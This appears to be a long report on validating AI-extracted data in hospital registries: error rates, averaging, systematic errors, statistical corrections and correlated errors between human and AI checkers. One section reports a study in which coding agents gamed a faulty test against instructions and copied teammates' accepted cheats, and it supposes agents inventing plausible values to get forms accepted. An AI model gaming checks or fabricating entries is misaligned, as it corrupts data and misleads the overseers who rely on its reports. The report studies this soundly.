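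Other studies show the same decline, usually over a smaller range. Chen and colleagues (2026) found that several models matched human accuracy on yes-or-no fields from the notes of lung disease patients and did worse on fields with more options. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Clinical Abstraction of Electronic Health Records*, Manghnani, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 222 lung cancer records for the company Tempus. The system's agreement with abstractors, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was at least 0.96 for demographic details and between 0.81 and 0.86 for first treatments.

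A model can also fail on one field while doing well on similar ones. In the stroke study by Zhong and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B did well on questions about stents and other procedures. But when it disagreed with the staff about whether a patient had had an intracranial angioplasty (the widening of an artery in the brain with a balloon), the expert panel sided with the staff 95% of the time. Doctors described the procedure in several different ways, and the model often didn't recognise it. The paper reports that the model outperformed the staff on seven fields, but one of these, intracranial stenting, was a tie, with each right half the time.

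### The effect of averaging

The same cardiac answers give three different overall accuracies.

| How the average is taken | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every answer counts equally | 89.6% |
| Every question counts equally | 84.0% |
| Every question with at least 20 answers counts equally | 91.5% |

If question $j$ has $n_j$ answers and an accuracy of $a_j$, and there are $J$ questions, the first two averages are

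$$\frac{\sum_j n_j a_j}{\sum_j n_j}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{J}\sum_j a_j$$

The averages differ because the models did worse on questions that apply to only a few patients. The 75 questions with fewer than 20 answers must have averaged about 68% for the other figures to be right. These questions have little effect on the first average, and the third excludes them.

The right average depends on what the hospital wants to know. An average that counts every answer equally shows how many errors the abstractors would have to correct. A researcher studying a rare complication needs the accuracy on the question about that complication, and the 89.6% figure could be badly misleading.

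The mix of fields matters here too. In the table of question types, the models averaged about 95% on the first four types and 74% on the last two. On a form split equally between the two groups, they would score about 85% instead of 91.5%. A vendor could truthfully advertise 91.5% to a hospital whose registry asks mostly for interpretation, even though the models are less accurate on those questions.

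In the study by Neuse and colleagues, MedGemma 3 was 69.3% accurate overall. It averaged 92% on nine of the 12 fields and scored zero on the other three, for which it extracted nothing. A hospital could reject the model for being wrong on nearly a third of fields, or it could use the model for the nine and have clinicians fill in the other three.

In the ultrasound results, the best model's accuracy was 97.3% on dates, 92.7% on numbers, 80.0% on text and 77.3% on categories. Nearly all the fields were categories, so the weighted average of these figures is about 78%, but the paper gives 86.0% overall and doesn't explain the difference. It also counts a field as correct when the model and the reference standard both mark it as not mentioned in the report. We don't know what an empty form would have scored, so we can't tell how much of the 86% reflects information the model found.

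## Checking for errors that repeat across records

Even if an AI's error rate matches the abstractors' on every type of field, a researcher could still reach a wrong conclusion with the AI's data and the right one with the abstractors'. This is because the effect of errors on a study depends on which records contain them.

Random errors, such as typos, have no consistent direction and are equally likely in any record, while systematic errors recur in the same direction under the same conditions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the example of a model that consistently misclassifies certain topics.

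### The same error rate, opposite findings

Two hospitals treat 1,000 patients each, and their true complication rates are 20% and 15%. At each hospital, the registry's complications field is wrong for 7% of patients.

| | First hospital | Second hospital | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True complication rate | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| Reported, if the errors are random | 24.2% | 19.9% | 4.3 points |
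| Reported, if the first hospital's errors are all missed complications and the second's are all false ones | 13% | 22% | −9 points |

Each hospital has 70 wrong fields whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors make the gap between the hospitals a little smaller, but systematic errors make the safer hospital look much more dangerous than the other.

Checking the overall complication rate wouldn't reveal the problem. The true rate for the two hospitals together is 17.5%. The systematic errors cancel out and leave the measured rate at exactly 17.5%, while the random errors raise it to about 22%. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows the same problem with numerical scores. If a model scores one group half a point too high and another half a point too low, its average error is zero, but the difference between the groups is wrong by a full point.

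Real errors will rarely divide as neatly as in the table, but something similar can happen whenever a comparison includes data from two processes, such as when a hospital switches from abstractors to an AI. Suppose the true complication rate is 10% every year. The abstractors miss a fifth of complications and record no false ones, so they get 2% of fields wrong and report a rate of 8%. The AI misses none but wrongly records a complication for 2% of the other patients, so it gets 1.8% of fields wrong and reports a rate of 11.8%. The AI passes a test of parity, but the hospital's complication rate appears to rise by almost half in the year of the switch.

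### What random errors cost

When both hospitals miss the same share $m$ of complications and wrongly record one for the same share $f$ of other patients, the reported gap is $1-m-f$ times the true one, as in the calculation for absolute limits. Statisticians usually write this shrinkage factor in terms of sensitivity ($Se=1-m$), the share of real complications that the registry records, and specificity ($Sp=1-f$), the share of other patients whom it correctly records as having none:

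$$1-m-f=Se+Sp-1$$

In the example, sensitivity and specificity are both 93%, so the factor is 0.86 and a gap of 5 points becomes 4.3.

A smaller gap takes more patients to detect. The number needed is roughly proportional to one over the square of the gap, so the errors multiply it by about

$$\frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

With a shrinkage factor of 0.86, a study needs 35% more patients. The full increase here is larger, because the reported rates are closer to 50% than the true rates are and so vary more from sample to sample. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 900 patients per hospital with perfect data and about 1,460 with the random errors. Garza and colleagues say that published error rates could require samples at least 20% larger.

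Collecting more data doesn't help in the same way when errors are systematic. The true gap between the two hospitals is 5 points, and the table shows the 95% confidence interval for it.

| Patients per hospital | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.8 to 9.4 points | −13.7 to −4.3 points |
| 50,000 | 3.8 to 4.8 points | −9.5 to −8.5 points |

With random errors, a larger sample makes it clear that the first hospital has the higher rate. The larger sample doesn't restore the missing 0.7 points, but a researcher who knows the sensitivity and specificity can. With systematic errors, a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain. *Exposure variables in veterinary epidemiology* warns researchers with very large datasets about such precise but biased estimates.

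The shrinkage formula requires only that sensitivity and specificity be the same at both hospitals, so missed and false complications don't have to balance. An AI that missed a fifth of complications everywhere would be making a systematic error, but it would report rates of 16% and 12%, keeping the hospitals in the right order. The errors most likely to reverse a finding are those more common in one of the groups being compared. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes the general point that errors related to a study's own variables can bias its result in any direction.

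Even random errors can do more than shrink a result if they occur in a field the researcher adjusts for. If one hospital treats sicker patients and a researcher adjusts for this using a severity field with random errors, the adjustment will be incomplete and the hospital will look worse than it is. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* says it may be "patently untrue" that measurement error only weakens effects.

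### How random people's errors are

Some human errors look random. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) compared a trial's original data with a version that monitors had checked against patients' medical records. Thirteen of the 533 patients had different dates of death in the two versions. Two of the dates differed only in the year and several others by a day or two, which suggests copying mistakes. The differences showed no pattern across treatments or hospitals.

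But people who use the same form or instructions can make the same mistake, as many of ECHO's trainees did with the field on prenatal care.

A larger example comes from SEER, the US National Cancer Institute's cancer registry programme. Its data included results of the PSA test, a blood test that doctors use to assess prostate cancer. The PSA field had an implied decimal point, so it was easy to enter a value ten times too high or too low. In 2015 the institute removed all PSA values from the current data, according to The ASCO Post's *National Cancer Institute Pulls PSA Data From SEER*. SEER says the concerns about the values came from a routine exercise in which registrars abstracted standardised cases. It then audited PSA values for nearly all invasive prostate cancers diagnosed in 2012, and restored the values in its April 2017 data release.

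The number of abstractors also affects how systematic the errors are. A registry that receives data from 200 hospitals combines the work of several hundred abstractors, and many of their individual quirks cancel out. At a hospital with one abstractor, that person's quirks don't cancel out, so replacing the abstractor with an AI may not make the errors any more systematic.

If all 200 hospitals buy the same AI, one misreading could affect every record in the registry and make the national complication rate badly wrong. Comparisons between hospitals might become fairer, because the same model would read everyone's notes, whereas different teams of abstractors may interpret a question differently. But this holds only if the model reads every hospital's notes equally well. If it misreads one common template, the hospitals that use that template will look different from the rest.

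A repeated error is also easier to find and correct. Suppose 3,500 of 50,000 records have a wrong value. If the errors are unrelated, somebody has to reread all 50,000 records to find them. If they all come from one misreading, a reviewer may recognise it after a few examples, and the hospital can change the instructions and run the AI again on every record. *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* (2025) gives an example from ordinary software. The researchers checked a sample of patients and discovered that a program for extracting data from medical records was written to expect vital signs for every visit, so they knew which part of the program to improve.

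### Trials reanalysed after checking

Several research teams have checked a finished study's data against the original records and then repeated the analysis. In three randomised trials, the checks barely changed the main result. The hazard ratios in the table compare how quickly deaths, or deaths and relapses, occurred in the two treatment groups.

| Trial | What the checks changed | Main result |
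|---|---|---|
| Advanced cancer, 533 patients | Corrected or added a date of death for 7.9% of patients | Hazard ratio 1.18 before and after |
| ICON6, ovarian cancer, 486 patients | Found copying errors in 0.47% of the most important fields, besides other corrections | Hazard ratio 0.57 before and after |
| I-SPY COVID, 333 of 1,111 patients checked | Changed 0.36% of fields | No change in conclusions |

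The first row comes from Tudur Smith and colleagues. They also found that the time until a patient's cancer progressed or the patient died differed between the two versions of the data for about a quarter of patients, but the hazard ratio moved only from 1.29 to 1.30.

The checks also took a lot of time and money. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* (Embleton-Thirsk, Deane and colleagues, 2019) reports that the checks took 594 days of site visits. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost for I-SPY COVID at $6.1 million, or about $4,900 for each field that changed.

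These results are reassuring about random errors, but a registry shouldn't rely on them too much. The trials assigned patients to treatments at random, so the same hospitals and staff supplied data on both groups, and most errors would have affected both alike. A registry that compares hospitals lacks this safeguard. The checks were also imperfect, and in the advanced cancer trial the monitors overlooked four ineligible patients and 35 scans that were in the original data. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, a review of studies of such checks, found no absolute measure of their accuracy.

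Fields that required judgement changed more. In the advanced cancer trial, the odds of tumour shrinkage were 2.45 times as high with the new treatment in the original data, but 1.67 times as high in the checked data, mostly because the two versions included different scans. In ICON6, independent radiologists reread the scans without knowing who had received the drug, and the hazard ratio rose from 0.57 to 0.64, a somewhat smaller benefit. Neither change overturned its trial's conclusion.

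A few corrections can greatly change the measured rate of a rare outcome. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* (Vlaminck, Cools and colleagues, 2020) describes four trials of a drug for intestinal worms in which a second person recounted the eggs on about a tenth of the microscope slides. The corrections didn't change any conclusion about how well the drug worked. But in Tanzania, they raised the recorded share of children with moderate or heavy hookworm infections from 1.6% to 3.8%, a difference of about seven children out of 315.

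The largest changes came in a nonrandomized study. For *The impact of data quality and source data verification on epidemiologic inference* (2019), Giganti, Shepherd and colleagues audited 250 records from HIV clinics in Latin America and the Caribbean and found discrepancies in 17.1% of the values they checked. The clinics then revised their databases, and two years later the team repeated its analysis.

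| | Before the audit | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died within three years of starting treatment | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| Hazard ratio for a new AIDS-related illness, patients with a history of AIDS against others | 7.55 | 2.04 |

Most of the differences between the two databases were values missing from the earlier one. Missing deaths don't count as random error here, because they can only lower the death rate. The audit may not account for all of the changes, though. The clinics had added about 3,100 patients, and the network had changed how it recorded patients' history of AIDS, which may explain part of the fall in the hazard ratio.

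### Conclusions from text that AI has labelled

The largest test of AI labels comes from social science. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto was economically left-wing or right-wing. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones, using people's labels and then the models'. They counted a conclusion from the models' labels as wrong if it differed from the one that people's labels supported.

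Even the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, which is the average of two error rates. With GPT-4o's labels, the tests found a difference in 26% of cases where people's labels showed none, and missed or reversed 36% of the differences that people's labels showed. Conclusions based on the smallest models' labels were wrong about 50% of the time, hardly better than the 53% for labels assigned at random.

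On one task, some labels scored 93% on the team's version of the F1 score but led to wrong conclusions half the time. For several models and tasks, the models' errors did more harm than the same amount of random error, which suggests that some were systematic. A model could pass the Alternative Annotator Test and still produce unreliable conclusions.

These results don't show that nearly a third of all findings from AI-labelled data are false. Many of the wrong conclusions came from results close to the 5% significance threshold, where changing a few labels can make a significant result non-significant. The models are also old, and the team limited their answers to 20 tokens (word fragments), which left no room to reason before answering. Newer models would probably do better.

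The study also doesn't show that people would do better than the models, because it treated people's labels as the truth and left out texts on which they had disagreed. A fair test of whether the models match people would give the same texts to a second team of people and count how often their labels changed the conclusions.

The study gives hospitals a good reason to settle on a model and its instructions before anyone analyses the data. For 94% of the hypotheses where people's labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and instructions produced a statistically significant difference, so someone who kept trying new instructions could find almost any result they wanted.

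### Error tables for each group

The most direct way to look for uneven errors is to count missed and false events separately in each group that people will compare. For the two hospitals with systematic errors, the table would look like this:

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the field | 7% | 7% |
| Real complications missed | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0 of 150 |
| Patients wrongly recorded as having one | 0 of 800 | 70 of 850 (8.2%) |

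The top row shows no problem, but the other two clearly show that nobody should compare these hospitals. A registry might make similar tables for different years, treatments, age groups or medical record formats. It can't do this for every group, so it should start with the comparisons it publishes.

Missed events are harder to count than false ones. A reviewer can find false ones by reading a sample of the records where the AI reported a complication, but the missed ones are scattered among the much larger number of records where it reported none. In an example from *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), 13% of the postings have the feature of interest and the AI misses 55% of those, so a random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses, spread over ten groups. Correcting the missed cases removed all of the bias in that study, while correcting the false ones removed none.

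A hospital can find more misses by checking extra records where misses are likely, such as those of patients who stayed unusually long. It then has to weight each record by the inverse of its chance of selection, or its estimate of the miss rate will be too high. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a sample chosen for convenience can be wrong, which would make any correction based on them wrong too.

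### Consistency checks

Software can search every record for impossible or unlikely combinations, such as a discharge dated before the admission. This takes little effort because it needs no reference standard. Flatiron Health's *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* points out that a date can be wrong by a few days and still put events out of order. A test that accepts any date within 30 days of the true one would count that date as correct, but a check on the order of events could catch the error.

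These checks miss any error that leaves the record plausible. If an AI overlooks both a complication and its treatment, the record will be consistent and show a patient who recovered well. It therefore also helps to compare totals. If one hospital's complication rate halves in the month it starts using a new template, someone should read a few of its records from that month.

An outside source of the same facts is better still. Tudur Smith and colleagues also obtained dates of death from Britain's national register and got the same hazard ratio of 1.18. They estimate that getting the register data cost about £2,000, compared with £21,400 for checking survival data at the hospitals.

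### Correcting results with a human-checked sample

If a hospital knows the AI's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct a reported rate without finding the individual errors. The reported rate is $Se\,p+(1-Sp)(1-p)$, and solving for the true rate $p$ gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$p=\frac{\text{reported rate}-(1-Sp)}{Se+Sp-1}$$

At the first hospital in the table of errors, sensitivity is 65% and specificity is 100%, so a reported rate of 13% becomes 13/0.65, or 20%. At the second, the same formula corrects 22% to 15%. These corrected rates are right only because each hospital used its own figures. With the pooled figures for the two hospitals (80% sensitivity and 95.8% specificity), the corrected rates would be about 11.6% and 23.4%. The second hospital would still wrongly appear to have the higher rate, and the gap would be larger than before the correction.

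A related method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Run the AI on all the records and calculate the complication rate.
2. Have people check a random sample of the same records.
3. Work out how far the AI's rate in the sample is from the people's rate.
4. Add that difference to the AI's rate for all the records.

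Suppose the AI reports complications in 13% of 50,000 records. People check a random sample of 500 and find a rate 7 points higher than the AI's for the same records, so the corrected estimate is 20%. If the AI's only errors are missed complications, the margin of error is about 2.3 points, compared with 3.5 points using the 500 human answers alone. The AI's answers are useful despite their systematic errors because the sample provides a measure of the bias. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes this method and design-based supervised learning, which applies the same idea to more complicated analyses.

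A hospital without a reference standard has fewer options. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction that uses at least three imperfect sets of labels from people or models. It also notes that labels that are more than 90% accurate can bias a result if researchers ignore the errors.

*Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* explains that correcting an estimate for bias makes it more variable and can't recover the true value for any one person. A corrected complication rate therefore doesn't help a doctor reading the record of a patient whose complication was left out.

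Baumann and colleagues found that the extra uncertainty can be severe. Without correction, mixing human and AI labels led to false findings in 30% to 38% of the cases with no real difference. The best correction reduced this to about 5%, but the corrected analyses missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences. On average, 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used the AI's labels. AI labels add less to human ones when the AI is less accurate, so this result is consistent with the example of the 50,000 records, where the AI was wrong only 7% of the time.

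Every such correction also assumes that the human answers are right. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025) found that the reference standard was wrong in several cases where a model seemed to have reported something false. Correcting towards the reference standard in those cases would have made the results worse.

### Flatiron Health's VALID framework

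Flatiron Health, a company that supplies cancer data to researchers and drug makers, has combined several of these checks in a framework called VALID. Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, describe its three parts:

- Compare the AI with expert abstractors on each field.
- Search the data automatically for inconsistent or implausible values.
- Repeat known analyses and see whether the AI's data give the same results as human-abstracted data or an outside source.

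They also recommend dividing the accuracy figures by demographic group.

The company has since applied the framework to prostate cancer. *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer (PC) Real-World* (Ward, Qian and colleagues, 2026) covers 373,524 American patients, and *Extending the Validation of Accuracy* (Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,901 British patients.

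| Check | AI's data | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| US: F1 score, first diagnosis and its date | 2.1 points lower | Abstractors |
| US: F1 score, spread of the cancer and its date | 2.1 points lower | Abstractors |
| US: F1 score, whether the cancer still responds to hormone treatment | 0.5 points lower | Abstractors |
| US: median survival, hormone-blocking drugs | 25.3 months | 24.4 months, abstracted data |
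| US: median survival, PARP inhibitors (another type of drug) | 15.8 months | 15.9 months, abstracted data |
| UK: one-year survival, stage IV | 85.4% | 84.3%, national registry |
| UK: cancer had already spread at diagnosis | 18.6% | 16.4%, national registry |

The AI had a lower F1 score than the abstractors on all three American measures and on both British ones that Lhoste and colleagues report. It would fail a strict test of parity on all five, but would pass if the test allowed a three-point margin. The test sets contained between 349 and 587 patients, so the exact size of a two-point gap is uncertain.

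All the researchers worked for Flatiron, which sells the data. *High-quality, validated AI-enabled research* (Hankinson, 2026) calls the American survival results "clinically interchangeable", and they differ by less than a month. But two datasets can have the same median survival and still disagree about many individual patients, just as the two hospitals' systematic errors left their combined complication rate unchanged.

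The comparison with the national registry is more independent, because other people collected its data. It is also harder to interpret, because Flatiron's British patients may differ from the country's patients as a whole. The 2.2-point difference in the share of cancers that had already spread could therefore be an error or a real difference between the two groups.

Most of these checks cover whole groups of patients on one treatment, so they don't show whether the AI makes errors more often for some patients, for example older ones or those at a particular hospital. The framework provides for reporting accuracy by subgroup, but neither prostate study does so in its published summary. A researcher who wants to compare such groups should first ask the company for those figures.

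## Checking whether a second reader catches the errors

An error doesn't harm a registry if someone corrects it before the data arrive. At Fairview, an abstractor checks each answer the AI gives. Another hospital might have an abstractor and an AI fill in the same form separately and then compare their answers, or use one AI to check another. All of these arrangements catch an error only if the second reader gets right what the first got wrong, so they miss it when both misread the same sentence in the same way.

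### The chance that both readers are wrong

Suppose two abstractors fill in the same form separately, and each gets a share $p$ of the fields wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on $p^2$ of the fields. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

This is because the chance of two events both happening is the product of their separate chances plus their covariance. An event with probability $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$, and the covariance of two such events is $\rho$ times that. (Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two readers of one field. In the design effect, it was the correlation between two fields in one record.)

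The table uses the pooled error rate for abstraction, 6.57%.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Both wrong, per 10,000 fields | Share of the first reader's errors that the second also makes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 105 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 197 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 350 | 53% |
| 1 | 657 | 100% |

Comparing the two sets of answers misses only the fields where both abstractors gave the same wrong answer. Two wrong answers always match on a yes-or-no field, but they may differ on a date field, for instance if one abstractor used the ambulance notes and the other used the triage notes. If 60% of the joint errors were identical, a comparison would miss 210 of the 350 joint errors in the row for a correlation of 0.5.

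Correlated errors also make the abstractors look more accurate than they are. Two abstractors with independent errors would disagree on about 1,230 of every 10,000 yes-or-no fields. With a correlation of 0.5, they would disagree on about 610. A manager who saw disagreements fall by half might conclude that the work had improved, even though eight times as many errors were getting through.

### Double data entry

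Double data entry gives a rough test of whether two people's errors are independent. At the pooled error rate for single entry, 0.29%, two typists with independent errors would both be wrong on only 0.08 fields per 10,000. The pooled error rate for double entry is 14 per 10,000, more than 160 times as high. If both typists made the same error in each of those 14 fields, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.48.

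The true correlation could be much lower, because the two pooled rates come from different studies, with different forms and staff. Projects may also choose double entry when they expect the data to be hard to type.

Another possibility is that the third person, who settles the differences, makes mistakes. Two typists who each get 0.29% of fields wrong would disagree on about 58 fields per 10,000. If the third person chose the wrong answer for a quarter of those, that alone would leave about 14 errors.

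Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, planted errors in 20 data sheets and asked 412 students to find and correct them. Some of the students typed the data again and resolved the mismatches between the two versions. Whenever they left an error behind, they had made the two versions match, sometimes by adding a new error. The paper suggests telling people to match the original sheet instead, and perhaps giving the mismatches to someone new.

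Some of the 14 errors are probably ones that both typists made. If a handwritten 1 looks like a 7, both may type a 7. Tiredness could also lead both to make errors in the same places. Mauri, Karampoiki and colleagues (*Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact*, 2008) checked the typing of 6,446 questionnaires from a Greek health survey. In the first batch, random checks found errors in 0.55% of entries near the start of the form and 3.64% near the end. The error rate was also higher near the end in the other three batches. They attribute this to fatigue. But one person did all the typing, and the questions at the start and end of the form were different, so this only hints that two typists would make errors in the same places. Mauri and colleagues also cite a trial in which double entry did not significantly reduce errors compared with single entry.

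### Fields that are hard for everyone

The best-known test of independence comes from software. Engineers had proposed making critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking the majority result, an approach called N-version programming. If the programs fail independently, two of three will rarely fail at once.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million randomly generated cases.

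Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, and the paper's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two of the cases, eight programs failed. Different backgrounds were not enough to prevent shared faults, which appeared in programs from different universities and in the one written by the most experienced real-time programmer.

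Some of the shared mistakes were simple gaps in reasoning. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of any problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same faults. When they asked the students which parts had been difficult, the answers were "surprisingly similar". Another possible explanation they give is that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones.

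The effect of hard items is easy to calculate. Suppose field $i$ has its own error rate $p_i$, the same for both readers, and the readers' errors on that field are independent. Across the whole form, the share of fields that both get wrong is the average of $p_i^2$, which is

$$p^2+\text{Var}(p_i)$$

where $p$ is the average error rate and $\text{Var}(p_i)$ is the variance of the error rates between fields. So the two readers' errors are correlated over the form as a whole even if the readers have nothing in common. Say abstractors get half of the hardest tenth of fields wrong and 1.7% of the rest. Their average error rate is still 6.57%, but both are wrong on about 250 fields per 10,000 instead of 43, and nearly all of those are hard fields. For such fields, a clearer definition in the abstractors' guide may do more good than a second reader.

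In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected. Most of the faulty programs failed the same two of the specification's 15 conditions. These required the smallest circle enclosing three points, but many programs calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be larger.

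Voting still reduced failures, from 387 cases for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. But one program caused more than half of all the failures, and the other two in its group could usually outvote it. Without that program, the average program would have failed on about 173 cases, so voting did much more to remove one bad program's errors than the shared ones. The worst groups still failed on 419 cases.

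### Using a second model as the checker

A hospital may hope that a model from a different company will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
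|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A hospital that chose the two most accurate models could therefore end up with two that make similar mistakes.

These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of $\rho$. They show how many joint errors a comparison of answers would miss. The figures for random picking are also easy to exceed, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's rate of agreement with the rate at which other models choose the same wrong answer to the same question. That adjustment matters for studying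 why models are alike, but not for a hospital, which misses the error whether the model or the question caused it.

A figure from forecasting looks much higher. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

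Putting 0.77 into the formula for two readers of a medical record would be a mistake. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. When something surprising happens, every reasonable forecaster has a large error in the same direction. Two forecasters who independently settled on similar cautious probabilities would therefore have highly correlated errors, even if they shared no misconception. A medical record, by contrast, usually contains the answer. The models are also old.

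Research on AI judges, models that choose the better of two answers, is closer to checking. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers on one benchmark, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight model was only 0.07. On a second benchmark, the leading models were hardly more accurate than the others, and the pattern was weaker.

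This raises the odd possibility that a worse model could be a better checker. If the two readers have different error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share of fields that both get wrong is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose the hospital's AI gets 3% of yes-or-no fields wrong. The error rates in the table are invented, and the correlations are the ones for AI judges.

| Second model | Its error rate | Correlation with the first | Both wrong, per 10,000 fields | Disagreements to settle, per 10,000 fields |
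|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 3% | 0.42 | 131 | 338 |
| A weaker, less similar model | 10% | 0.07 | 66 | 1,168 |

The weaker model halves undetected errors, but abstractors would have to settle more than three times as many disagreements and would get some wrong. The choice depends on how much abstractor time the hospital has. If the models vote and nobody settles the differences, accuracy matters more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that the most independent group of judges didn't always give the most accurate majority.

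Having one model check another from the same company is risky. The two Gemini models in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* were both too lenient, so if one had checked the other, it would probably have approved many of its mistakes.

Changing the instructions is a poor substitute for changing the model. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems, using five programming languages and three ways of wording the request. Letting three programs vote gave 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. That share fell below 30% when all three programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the wording.

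Adding more models eventually stops helping. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions, far more than the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. The 3% is based on only 22 questions in two sets, and the answer key may have been wrong for some of them. But if a registry has fields that every model gets wrong, a unanimous vote doesn't show that the answer is right.

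### Readers who see each other's answers

Two readers who would have made different mistakes can make the same one if the second sees the first's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows how strong this effect can be in AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and rejected correct code. They could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade.

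One model, gpt-5.6-luna, cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of what their teammates had submitted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Models differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

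A reviewer can catch a cheat without stopping other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. Warnings worked better. With one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after an honest agent posted a warning that the test was faulty, and two did after a second warning.

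All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and cheating on a test isn't the same as misreading a record. But a registry could have a similar problem if its software rejects forms with blank fields. An agent that couldn't find a patient's age might enter a plausible guess, and other agents that saw the form accepted might do the same. A hospital that uses a second AI as an independent reader should give it the record, a blank form and the guide, but nothing the first AI has written.

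### People checking an AI's answers

The same advice applies to people, but following it removes most of the savings. If an abstractor fills in the whole form before seeing the AI's answers, the hospital pays for a full abstraction as well as the AI. Most hospitals that buy such a tool will instead want the abstractor to check each of its answers and correct the wrong ones.

Looking over existing answers is a weak check. Barchard and colleagues compared four ways of finding the planted errors: retyping the data, comparing the entries with the sheet by eye, reading aloud with a partner, and reading aloud alone. Retyping was the slowest method and the most accurate by a clear margin. Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16.4% to 30.0% for human inspection in other fields, and expect visual checks of scanned data to be less effective than automatic on-screen checks.

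An abstractor who reviews AI output has a harder job than the students, who had a sheet of paper with the answer in a known place. The abstractor may have hundreds of notes. Software can help by highlighting the passage behind each answer, as Fairview's does, but the abstractor can then confirm that the passage supports the answer and miss a later note that contradicts it.

Reviewers may also come to rely too much on the AI. If the AI gets 3% of fields wrong, an abstractor will on average see more than 30 correct answers for each wrong one. The abstractor may naturally start approving answers without opening the record, especially if the hospital expects the review to be quick. The abstractor would then be wrong wherever the AI was, so their errors would depend on the AI's.

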